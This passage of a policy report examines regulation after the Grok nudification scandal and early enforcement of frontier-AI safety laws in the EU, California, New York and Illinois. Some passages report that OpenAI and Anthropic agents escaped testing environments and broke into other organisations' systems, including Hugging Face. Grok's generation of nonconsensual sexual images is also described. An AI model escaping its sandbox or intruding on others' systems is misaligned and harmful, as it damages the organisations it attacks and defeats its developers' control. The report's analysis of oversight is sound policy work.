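There is little evidence that these cases changed other frontier laboratories. The main evidence is Reuters' test, in which the reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused to produce any images and usually warned against making such pictures without consent. Reuters did not test Anthropic's Claude.

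OpenAI told Reuters that it had safeguards and was closely monitoring how people used its tools. Meta said its tools would not comply with requests for intimate images made without consent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply. OpenAI and Meta were describing their existing positions, so their statements do not show that either company changed anything because of Grok.

The refusals show that xAI could have done better. The Canadian commissioner similarly found that the companies could have built a less harmful image tool at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. Virginia makes the same comparison in its lawsuit and notes that xAI had marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. On this evidence, enforcement pushed an unusually permissive company towards what its rivals were already doing, but did not make those rivals raise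 their own standards.

It may still have discouraged them from lowering those standards. A laboratory considering a similar "spicy" feature could see what happened to xAI and drop the idea, and outsiders would probably never know. A change to a usage policy or system card (the document in which a laboratory describes a model's tests and limits) would be easier to find.

The evidence on companion chatbots and age checks is no stronger for frontier laboratories. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for children, but it is not a frontier laboratory. Hugging Face's new terms are a clearer example of a regulator influencing another AI company. But Hugging Face mainly distributes models built by others, so the terms don't show that OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic changed how they design their own models.

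## How incidents led to new laws

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom, the European Commission nor eSafety had fined X or xAI over Grok's images, but Britain, the European Union and Australia had all passed laws that year with new rules on AI-made intimate images. Many of these rules apply before any harm occurs and bind companies that had no part in the scandal. But much of what looks like a response to Grok was already under way in 2025.

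### How a scandal moves a waiting proposal

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect American policy. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms mainly one place or group and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. That timing puts defenders of the existing policy at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare an explanation before people start discussing the harm.

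A focusing event lets groups that already wanted a change argue that the existing policy has failed, but it rarely supplies a new policy. An organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy, while hurricanes had no comparable lobby, and Birkland found that this difference affected how Congress responded. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

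The Grok scandal fits this description well. It was sudden, most of the victims were women and girls, and regulators learned about it from the press when the public did. If Birkland is right, it should have sped up proposals that already had supporters more often than it created new ones. The dates of the new laws mostly support this, although the EU is a partial exception.

### Britain's new offences and duties

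| Measure | Before the scandal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent | Passed in 2025, not in force | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Offence of making or supplying a nudification tool | Announced in December 2025 | Became law on 29 April 2026; start date unclear |
| Removal of reported intimate images within 48 hours | A duty to remove illegal content quickly, with no fixed deadline | Became law on 29 April 2026; start date unclear |
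| Illegal content duties for more chatbots | Ofcom had explained the Act's limits in 2024 | Ministers have the power but must make regulations |
| Detection of known intimate images | Ofcom proposed it in June 2025 | In force since 30 September 2026 |

Parliament created the offence of creating or requesting intimate images in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, about six months before the scandal, but the government had not brought it into force. On 12 January 2026, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament in a statement about Grok that the government would now do so. The scandal therefore probably changed the offence's start date but not its content. The offence applies to the person who asks for the picture and places no safety duty on xAI. It may still have affected Grok indirectly, because X had promised to geoblock such images wherever they were illegal.

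The Crime and Policing Act 2026 puts more responsibility on companies. It makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool that can generate purported intimate images of a person, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says companies can commit the offence as well as individuals. A supplier can commit it before there is any victim. Read literally, the factsheet's wording would cover almost any capable image model, so the offence's scope depends heavily on the Act's exact definitions and defences.

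The government had announced this ban days before X released its editing feature. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* similarly traces that Act's online safety measures to announcements during 2025. The offence's start date is less clear. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the start date for the whole Crime and Policing Act, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists parts that still had to be brought into force in mid-2026, including changes to stalking protection orders.

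The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images as soon as reasonably practical after a report, and within 48 hours. They must also prevent people from uploading the same images again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). This should help victims whose pictures keep reappearing, but the 48 hours start only when an image is reported. At the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok could have made more than 500,000 sexualised images in that time.

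The chatbot provisions address the gap that kept Ofcom from investigating images made in the standalone Grok app. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the government to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, using powers in the Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* also describes a new offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain material.

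Ministers can extend the illegal content duties to private conversations in the standalone Grok app, but nothing changes for those conversations until they use that power. The public @grok account was arguably covered already. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that chatbots "like X's Grok" now have to protect users from illegal content. MLex more accurately described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope".

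In Britain, the scandal probably had its largest effect on these provisions. Ofcom's 2024 letter had already explained which chatbots the Online Safety Act covered. On 3 February 2026 Ofcom said publicly that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the Grok app, and Parliament passed the new power less than three months later. A real case that Ofcom couldn't investigate seems to have persuaded Parliament much more than a general explanation of the law.

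Ofcom introduced its own new measures through its codes of practice, which recommend ways for services to meet their duties. The measures use hash matching, which checks uploads against the digital fingerprints of known images, and Ofcom recommends a database such as StopNCII's. According to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum*, the measures apply to services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, including smaller services if the risk is high enough. A service can use another method if it proves that its safeguards are equally effective, according to MLex's *Online platforms face UK deadline to curb spread of illegal deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom has started a programme to check compliance, and its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* identifies pornography and messaging services as particularly high risk.

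Ofcom consulted on these measures in June 2025 as part of a larger package. In February 2026 it said it would fast-track the part on intimate images, and it made its decision on 18 May, leaving the broader measures for later in the year (MLex, *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026)). It cited the urgent need to protect women and girls. Ofcom had proposed the whole package at once but fast-tracked only this part, so the scandal probably brought it forward by a few months.

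Ofcom also overstated what the technology can do when it described it as blocking illegal images "at source", because hash matching can't recognise an image that Grok has just generated.

### The EU's ban on nudification systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Because it is in the AI Act, it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot counts as a search engine or part of a social network. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

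The ban applies to providers, which put AI systems on the market or into service, and to deployers, which use them. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider of a general image tool also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so criminal law, rather than the ban, applies to a man who uses AI at home to make a colleague appear undressed in a photograph.

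The regulation's recitals, which explain its reasoning, list possible safeguards for general models, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. These safeguards are adequate, even if imperfect, if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider has to account for foreseeable ways around them and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. What counts as reasonable depends on the system, including whether the provider has released it as open source.

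This test may be easier to enforce than a duty to assess risks. A regulator could send a system a fixed set of prompts and count how often it complied, as Reuters' reporters did with Grok. Repeated compliance would help show that the outcome is reproducible, and refusals by rival systems would help show what current safeguards can achieve. The regulator would not need to work out what the company foresaw before launch, which is a large part of Ofcom's task in its case against X.

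However, the regulator would need different prompts from Reuters', because the ban excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts, which include the buttocks, are not visible. Although Grok prompted the ban, the ban would miss many of the bikini and underwear pictures that caused the scandal on X. It fits the explicit material from Grok's own website much better. EU legislators defended the narrow wording as a way to limit interference with free expression.

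The European Commission's AI Office is the only enforcer for providers whose AI systems use a general-purpose model from the same company or group, or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It therefore supervises Grok both in the standalone app and on X. National authorities supervise other systems, which will include nudification sites built on someone else's model. They can ask the AI Office to look into a system it supervises, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act.

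The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million therefore faces at most €70,000, not much more than Ofcom's fine on Itai Tech. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that don't comply with its decisions, so a large company would gain less by delaying.

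NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but the companies had known the date since the summer. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers have to judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate.

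Of all the new rules, this ban is the one most likely to have resulted from the scandal. The Commission proposed the bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported using the bill to add a ban but warned that it would need careful drafting. By 1 April, both the Council, which represents member states, and the European Parliament wanted one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They agreed on the final text on 7 May.

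It is hard to explain why the ban entered the bill in those months without the Grok scandal, although the recitals refer to the "widespread use" of nudification systems without naming Grok, and people had campaigned against such tools for years. In Birkland's terms, supporters already had a bill to which they could add the ban, even though the Commission had not proposed one. Without the bill, the EU would probably have needed much longer to adopt one.

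### Australia's digital duty of care

The Grok scandal had much less influence on Australia's new law, the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the law grew out of an independent review of the 2021 Act, which found that the older law had not kept pace with changes online. Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care* notes that Zoe Daniel, an independent MP, had introduced a bill on the same idea in late 2024, but it lapsed. In September 2025, months before the scandal, the government had also announced its plan to restrict nudification services.

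The government responded to the review on 14 April 2026 and published a draft bill on 8 September, which passed on 25 November. The scandal may have increased support for the rules on fake nude images, but the main proposals did not depend on it.

Australia's Digital Duty of Care legislation requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, with separate obligations to protect people under 18, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) explains that services must identify risks and consider potentially addictive design when they assess them. The legislation brings Australia closer to the British and European approach.

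The quality of the risk assessments was one of the disputed points. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers how to make them more effective and how much they would burden companies. The bill also dealt with researchers' access to data and with "sock puppet identities", fictitious accounts that can show how a service treats its users. Such accounts could help eSafety test claims like those it had accepted from the four companion chatbot companies without checking.

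One amendment concerns chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, a different harm from those Australia's March 2026 codes address. A companion chatbot could comply with the codes and still encourage a lonely child to keep talking for hours.

The Act adds notices to remove fake nude material and powers to block nudification services, so eSafety no longer has to rely on companies agreeing to leave.

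The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, about twice the existing limit. To get the bill through the Senate, it accepted the Greens' amendment raising the maximum to 5% of global revenue, ABC News reports. The 5% maximum exceeds A$109 million only for companies with more than about A$2.2 billion in revenue, so the amendment targeted the largest platforms rather than nudification sites.

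The Act also lets people harmed by a breach of the duty sue the company, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). This resembles the combination of regulation and liability that Shavell recommended. Companies would face some risk even when eSafety was slow to act, although many victims would still find it hard to sue.

According to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, the September draft replaced the existing industry codes and standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations. This should eventually make disputes such as X's, over whether a code or a standard applies to it, much less important. The Act has passed, but not every duty necessarily began on 25 November. Until the new duties start, eSafety will presumably have to rely on the codes and standards for most of its work on AI services.

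The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. Companies that expect repeal have a reason to postpone expensive changes. The US ambassador has also objected, arguing that vague definitions of harm will lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

Other critics consider the duty too narrow. UTS (2026), an Australian university, argued that the draft was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or fundamental rights, which are central to the EU's Digital Services Act.

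### Would enforcing the existing laws have been enough?

Vergnolle asks whether Europe should add new provisions before it vigorously enforces the ones it has. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of Grok on its platform. In her view, the company chose to remove Grok's safeguards or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A company that ignored an existing duty for commercial reasons may also ignore a new one.

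New bans can also distract from weaker enforcement or from other changes in the law. The regulation that banned nudification also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi objects that the agreed text weakens the AI Act and emboldens industry lobbyists. The ban may have made the regulation easier for politicians to defend, although the Commission had proposed simplifying the AI Act before the scandal.

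Some evidence supports the worry that scandals produce narrow rules. The EU's ban covers one kind of image and leaves out many of the pictures that made Grok notorious. Australia's duty is far broader and came mainly from a planned review. But a narrow rule can be easier to enforce, and EU legislators might not have agreed on a broad one within a few months.

The main evidence for new rules comes from *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of deepfakes of politicians. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" such pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

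This figure overstates the number of fake images, because some results were old search records for content that may never have existed. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, but 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait. A victim can't report an image that nobody has made yet, so a system that relies on reports does nothing about these pages.

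Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's existing rules apply only after harm has occurred, rely on victims to find and report images, and impose their strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. Better enforcement of the Digital Services Act against X would not fix these problems.

Vergnolle's argument is convincing for the public @grok account, because the Commission could have used its existing powers sooner and the new ban adds little for pictures of women in bikinis. It is much less convincing for the standalone app and small nudification sites. The Grok investigations exposed gaps in Ofcom's and eSafety's powers that stricter use of their existing powers would not have closed.

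Even the new EU ban may not be enough against small offshore sites, since national authorities will have to find the owners and can impose only modest fines. Shultz and colleagues recommend due-diligence duties for the companies these sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars.

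## What rules set before release have changed at frontier laboratories

The laws that followed the Grok scandal mostly deal with particular harms, such as fake nude images. The EU and three American states also regulate the general AI models underneath products like Grok, and companies must follow many of these rules before they release a model. The rules bind frontier laboratories directly, so they should show whether rules set before release change what those laboratories do. But by early December 2026, regulators had hardly begun to enforce them.

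### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, into two tiers, partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Basic duties begin at 10²³ operations and heavier ones at 10²⁵, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also move a smaller model into the upper tier if the model poses a "systemic risk".

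Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers in the upper tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

The Act gives little detail about how to do this. The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and prepare a report for the AI Office on each upper-tier model before putting it on the EU market. CSIS notes that the company must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or it can't find suitable experts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the company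 must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risks. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it meets them.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the other two.

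| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties before release | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it | Publish a safety framework and a report on the new model | As in California, plus an ownership statement filed with the state | As in New York |
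| Outside testing or audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | As in California | Yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |
| Start | Duties on 2 August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

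None of these laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before launching a model. The AI Office can test a model and, in serious cases, order the company to withdraw it, but a laboratory can launch once it considers its own assessment adequate.

The American laws also cover a much narrower set of harms. They concern "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Fake nude images generated by Grok would not trigger these laws, however many it produced. The European rules are broader and include risks to fundamental rights.

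It isn't certain which laboratories the American laws cover. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because laboratories rarely publish how much computation they use, and Anthropic, which isn't on the list, has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

Europe could fine a laboratory with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, for a single violation. For a company that breaks California's law, bad publicity is a much greater risk than the fine.

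### The AI Office's first four months

The EU's amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but the Commission received its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission can demand documents, test models itself or have others test them, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It normally holds a "structured dialogue" with the company before giving such an order, and it can make any promises the company offers there binding. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

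The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

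In the most serious cases, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in mid-2026 that their AI agents had escaped testing environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

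Any case will have to address the AI Act's exemption for research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. Stanciuc, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission thinks they could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has a reasonable argument if the laboratory later released the same model, because a company can't assess a model's risks without testing it, and a test that lets the model attack somebody is a poor assessment. The argument is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market. If the lawyers are right, a laboratory could use a dangerous model internally for a long time without these duties applying.

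The Commission's inquiries about these breaches enforce rules set before release in response to incidents, much like Ofcom's case against X. The August requests are closer to routine supervision because the AI Office sent them to many companies, though they also came soon after the incidents became public.

The AI Office has announced no case against xAI over Grok's images. The Commission's announced case over them is under the Digital Services Act. xAI may have been among the companies that received requests in August, which Virkkunen didn't name. The AI Office would have had trouble bringing a case sooner, because its enforcement powers began seven months after the scandal and the AI Act's ban on nudification systems began only on 2 December.

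There is no known penalty under SB 53 either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this omission a mistake. Wiener had written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

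### What a year without enforcement showed

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. That year therefore shows what the duties achieve without fines.

The clearest evidence concerns summaries of training data. Euractiv had found that many companies published only cursory information or none. Virkkunen said the Commission was now writing to developers that hadn't published the required form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. These companies knew about the duty, but without a penalty it was evidently not enough to make them comply. A summary costs little compared with training a model, although it may expose them to copyright lawsuits.

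If the missing summaries appear in the months after the formal requests, that will be good evidence that enforcement matters, because the duty hasn't changed. It would be weaker evidence that enforcement affects safety testing, which is harder to check than whether a document exists.

The lack of fines so far doesn't prove that the rules have failed. A law can work without any cases if companies obey it from the start, and four months is a short time for an investigation. Ofcom needed more than six months to fine Itai Tech, a small company with an obvious breach. But supporters can't credit the rules with every safety measure at a frontier laboratory, because the laboratories took many of these measures before any law required them.

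### Promises that came before the laws

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 leading AI companies promised to publish such frameworks when they signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more companies joined later. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft that month. At that time, SB 53 was not yet law, and the AI Act's duties for these companies' models had not begun.

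The laws largely copied what companies were already doing. CSIS found that the strictest proposals in American states failed, while more modest ones that matched existing practice became law. None of the newer bills include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS also describes a small group of companies, academics and campaigners who influenced the European and American rules at about the same time. So it is hard to tell whether a laboratory's framework resembles the Code because the laboratory followed the Code or because the Code's drafters followed the laboratories.

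A law that copies existing practice can still be useful, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival releases a stronger model. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point and holds developers to their safety commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law. Such a rule would help when it led a laboratory to keep a promise it would otherwise have dropped, but outsiders could rarely identify such cases.

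The timing of model reports is a simpler check. Laboratories had long published "system cards" or "model cards" describing their tests, but not always on time. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card until August. SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release, so researchers could count how often each laboratory's report was late before and after January 2026. A drop in late reports would be modest but fairly direct evidence that the law had changed laboratories' behavior.

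### Which changes the laws explain

A few actions by laboratories since mid-2025 do have a plausible link to the new rules.

| Action | Did it closely follow a legal step? | Was it specific to where the rule applied? | Did the company give the rule as its reason? | Was the conduct new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI signs only the Code's safety chapter, July 2025 | Yes, just before the duties began | Yes | Partly | A new promise |
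| Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for SB 53, December 2025 | Yes, shortly before the law took effect | The document was, the practices were not | Yes | Mostly a new document about existing practices |
| OpenAI explains how its practices match the Code, July 2026 | Yes, two days before enforcement began | The document was, the practices may not be | Yes | Mostly an account of existing practices |
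| The EU's cybersecurity agency tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes, within six weeks of the start of enforcement | Yes | Not known | Apparently |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government testing before release, 2026 | No, the agreements were voluntary | No | No | Yes |

The two documents meet the test best, but they are the least impressive changes because a company can write such a document without testing a model any differently. Anthropic said it had already followed many of SB 53's requirements under its own policy. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's statement as an outline of how its existing work fits the Code.

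The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for testing. Cornelißen lists this among the events that followed the start of enforcement. But the agency isn't the AI Office, and both companies had strong reasons to cooperate after their agents' break-ins, so the new enforcement powers are only one possible cause.

The agreements with the US government seem to have had a different cause. CSIS reports that interest in safety rose in Washington after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House briefly considered a review of such models before release, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests before release.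 Government testing was a real change for xAI, but no law required it. A company may also volunteer because it expects a law if it doesn't, and looking only at legal requirements would miss that influence.

Companies' decisions on whether to sign the Code show which duties they most wanted to avoid. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, while Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected those on transparency and copyright, and criticised the copyright rules in particular. This suggests that xAI found safety reports easier to accept than questions about its training data. Companies that refuse to sign must still meet the Act's own duties.

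xAI's signature also did little for the people in Grok's pictures. The company signed the safety chapter five months before X released the image-editing feature. That chapter concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It does tell companies to consider fundamental rights as well, so the AI Office could ask what xAI did about that risk. Yet a company could follow the chapter's main requirements carefully and never test whether its model undresses strangers.

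Neither of two cases in which Europeans were denied access to models shows that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models delayed a release, although critics of European regulation often predict that laboratories will keep their models out of the EU. In the best-known case, which predates those rules, Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models that could handle images as well as text from the EU because of unpredictable regulation. That dispute concerned the use of Europeans' data for training, which falls under data protection law. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, because an American export control order barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using them.

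### How outsiders score the laboratories

Several groups have graded the laboratories, and their results at first seem to conflict. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative compared companies' published frameworks with the measures in the Code's safety chapter and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of overlap. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said in its AI Safety Index that the industry was "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals".

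The assessments differ mostly in what they measured. The Oxford researchers compared texts, so a company scored well if its framework contained the right promises. For the index, a panel of experts graded seven companies on public information and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade, and only three of the seven reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies on whether they had kept their Seoul commitments. It gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading laboratories a C or worse.

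These grades are imperfect because a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly, and because the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project both want stricter rules. Still, companies promised more than they could demonstrate, as one would expect if their frameworks were partly for show.

None of the three provides much evidence about the laws. The index figures date from mid-2025, before the AI Act's duties applied, and the Seoul commitments are voluntary. They are mainly useful as a baseline. If the same panel used the same questions in 2027, after a year of European enforcement, a general rise in grades would still have several possible explanations, including the incidents of 2026. A rise only in grades for what the laws require would be much stronger evidence that the laws had an effect.

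The AI Office could produce better evidence than any of these groups, because companies send it fuller reports on their models than they publish. It could release totals, such as how many reports it sends back as inadequate, without revealing commercial secrets.

### Laboratories assessing themselves

All these laws rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. In November 2026 three campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped draft the Code, made the same point about outside evaluation, saying companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

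The usual defence of letting companies design their own safety practices is that they know more than anybody else about their models, as Shavell's theory of regulation would suggest. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that early rules may be bad, but waiting leaves the public exposed. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them publish evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it learns enough about serious incidents.

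This is a good defence of a first law, but it holds only if somebody verifies what the companies publish, and legislators have repeatedly removed verification requirements from their bills. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to make companies hire outside evaluators, then removed that duty before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies' lobbying weakened California's law. Of the three American laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits, and those begin in 2028.

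The EU is better placed, because the AI Office can test models itself and fine companies that mislead it. But its evaluation unit has 36 people, so it can examine only a few models closely. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which should help it choose which models to examine. An employee could report, for example, that a test never took place, which the AI Office could not learn from documents alone.

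In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It made the request after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident seems to have changed the company's view of the law more than eight months of being subject to it.

### Cost and pace

The Trump administration objects mainly that state rules burden American companies in a race with China. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and KPMG (2026) warns that federal action could override some of them. Companies that operate nationally may also have to follow slightly different rules in several states.

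The burden is probably small, because the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the three states use nearly the same definitions. New York also charges large developers fees to pay for its new regulatory office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but a few companies of this size can afford to fund one office. However, if compliance costs little because laboratories already did most of what the laws require, the laws can't have changed much. Outside audits and tests would cost more, and they are also the requirements most likely to uncover problems.

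The definitions can also become outdated as technology improves. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53 has the same weakness, because better training methods can give a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations abilities that once needed far more. The EU partly addresses this by letting the AI Office designate a smaller model directly. California considered giving its attorney general a similar power, subject to the legislature's agreement, but later abandoned the idea.

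Duties written in general terms stay useful longer than rules that set numbers. A duty to "assess the model's risks" will still make sense in five years, but it lets the company decide what counts as an assessment. A rule that names a particular test is easier to enforce but may be obsolete within months. The Code is a sensible compromise because the EU can update it without amending the Act.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

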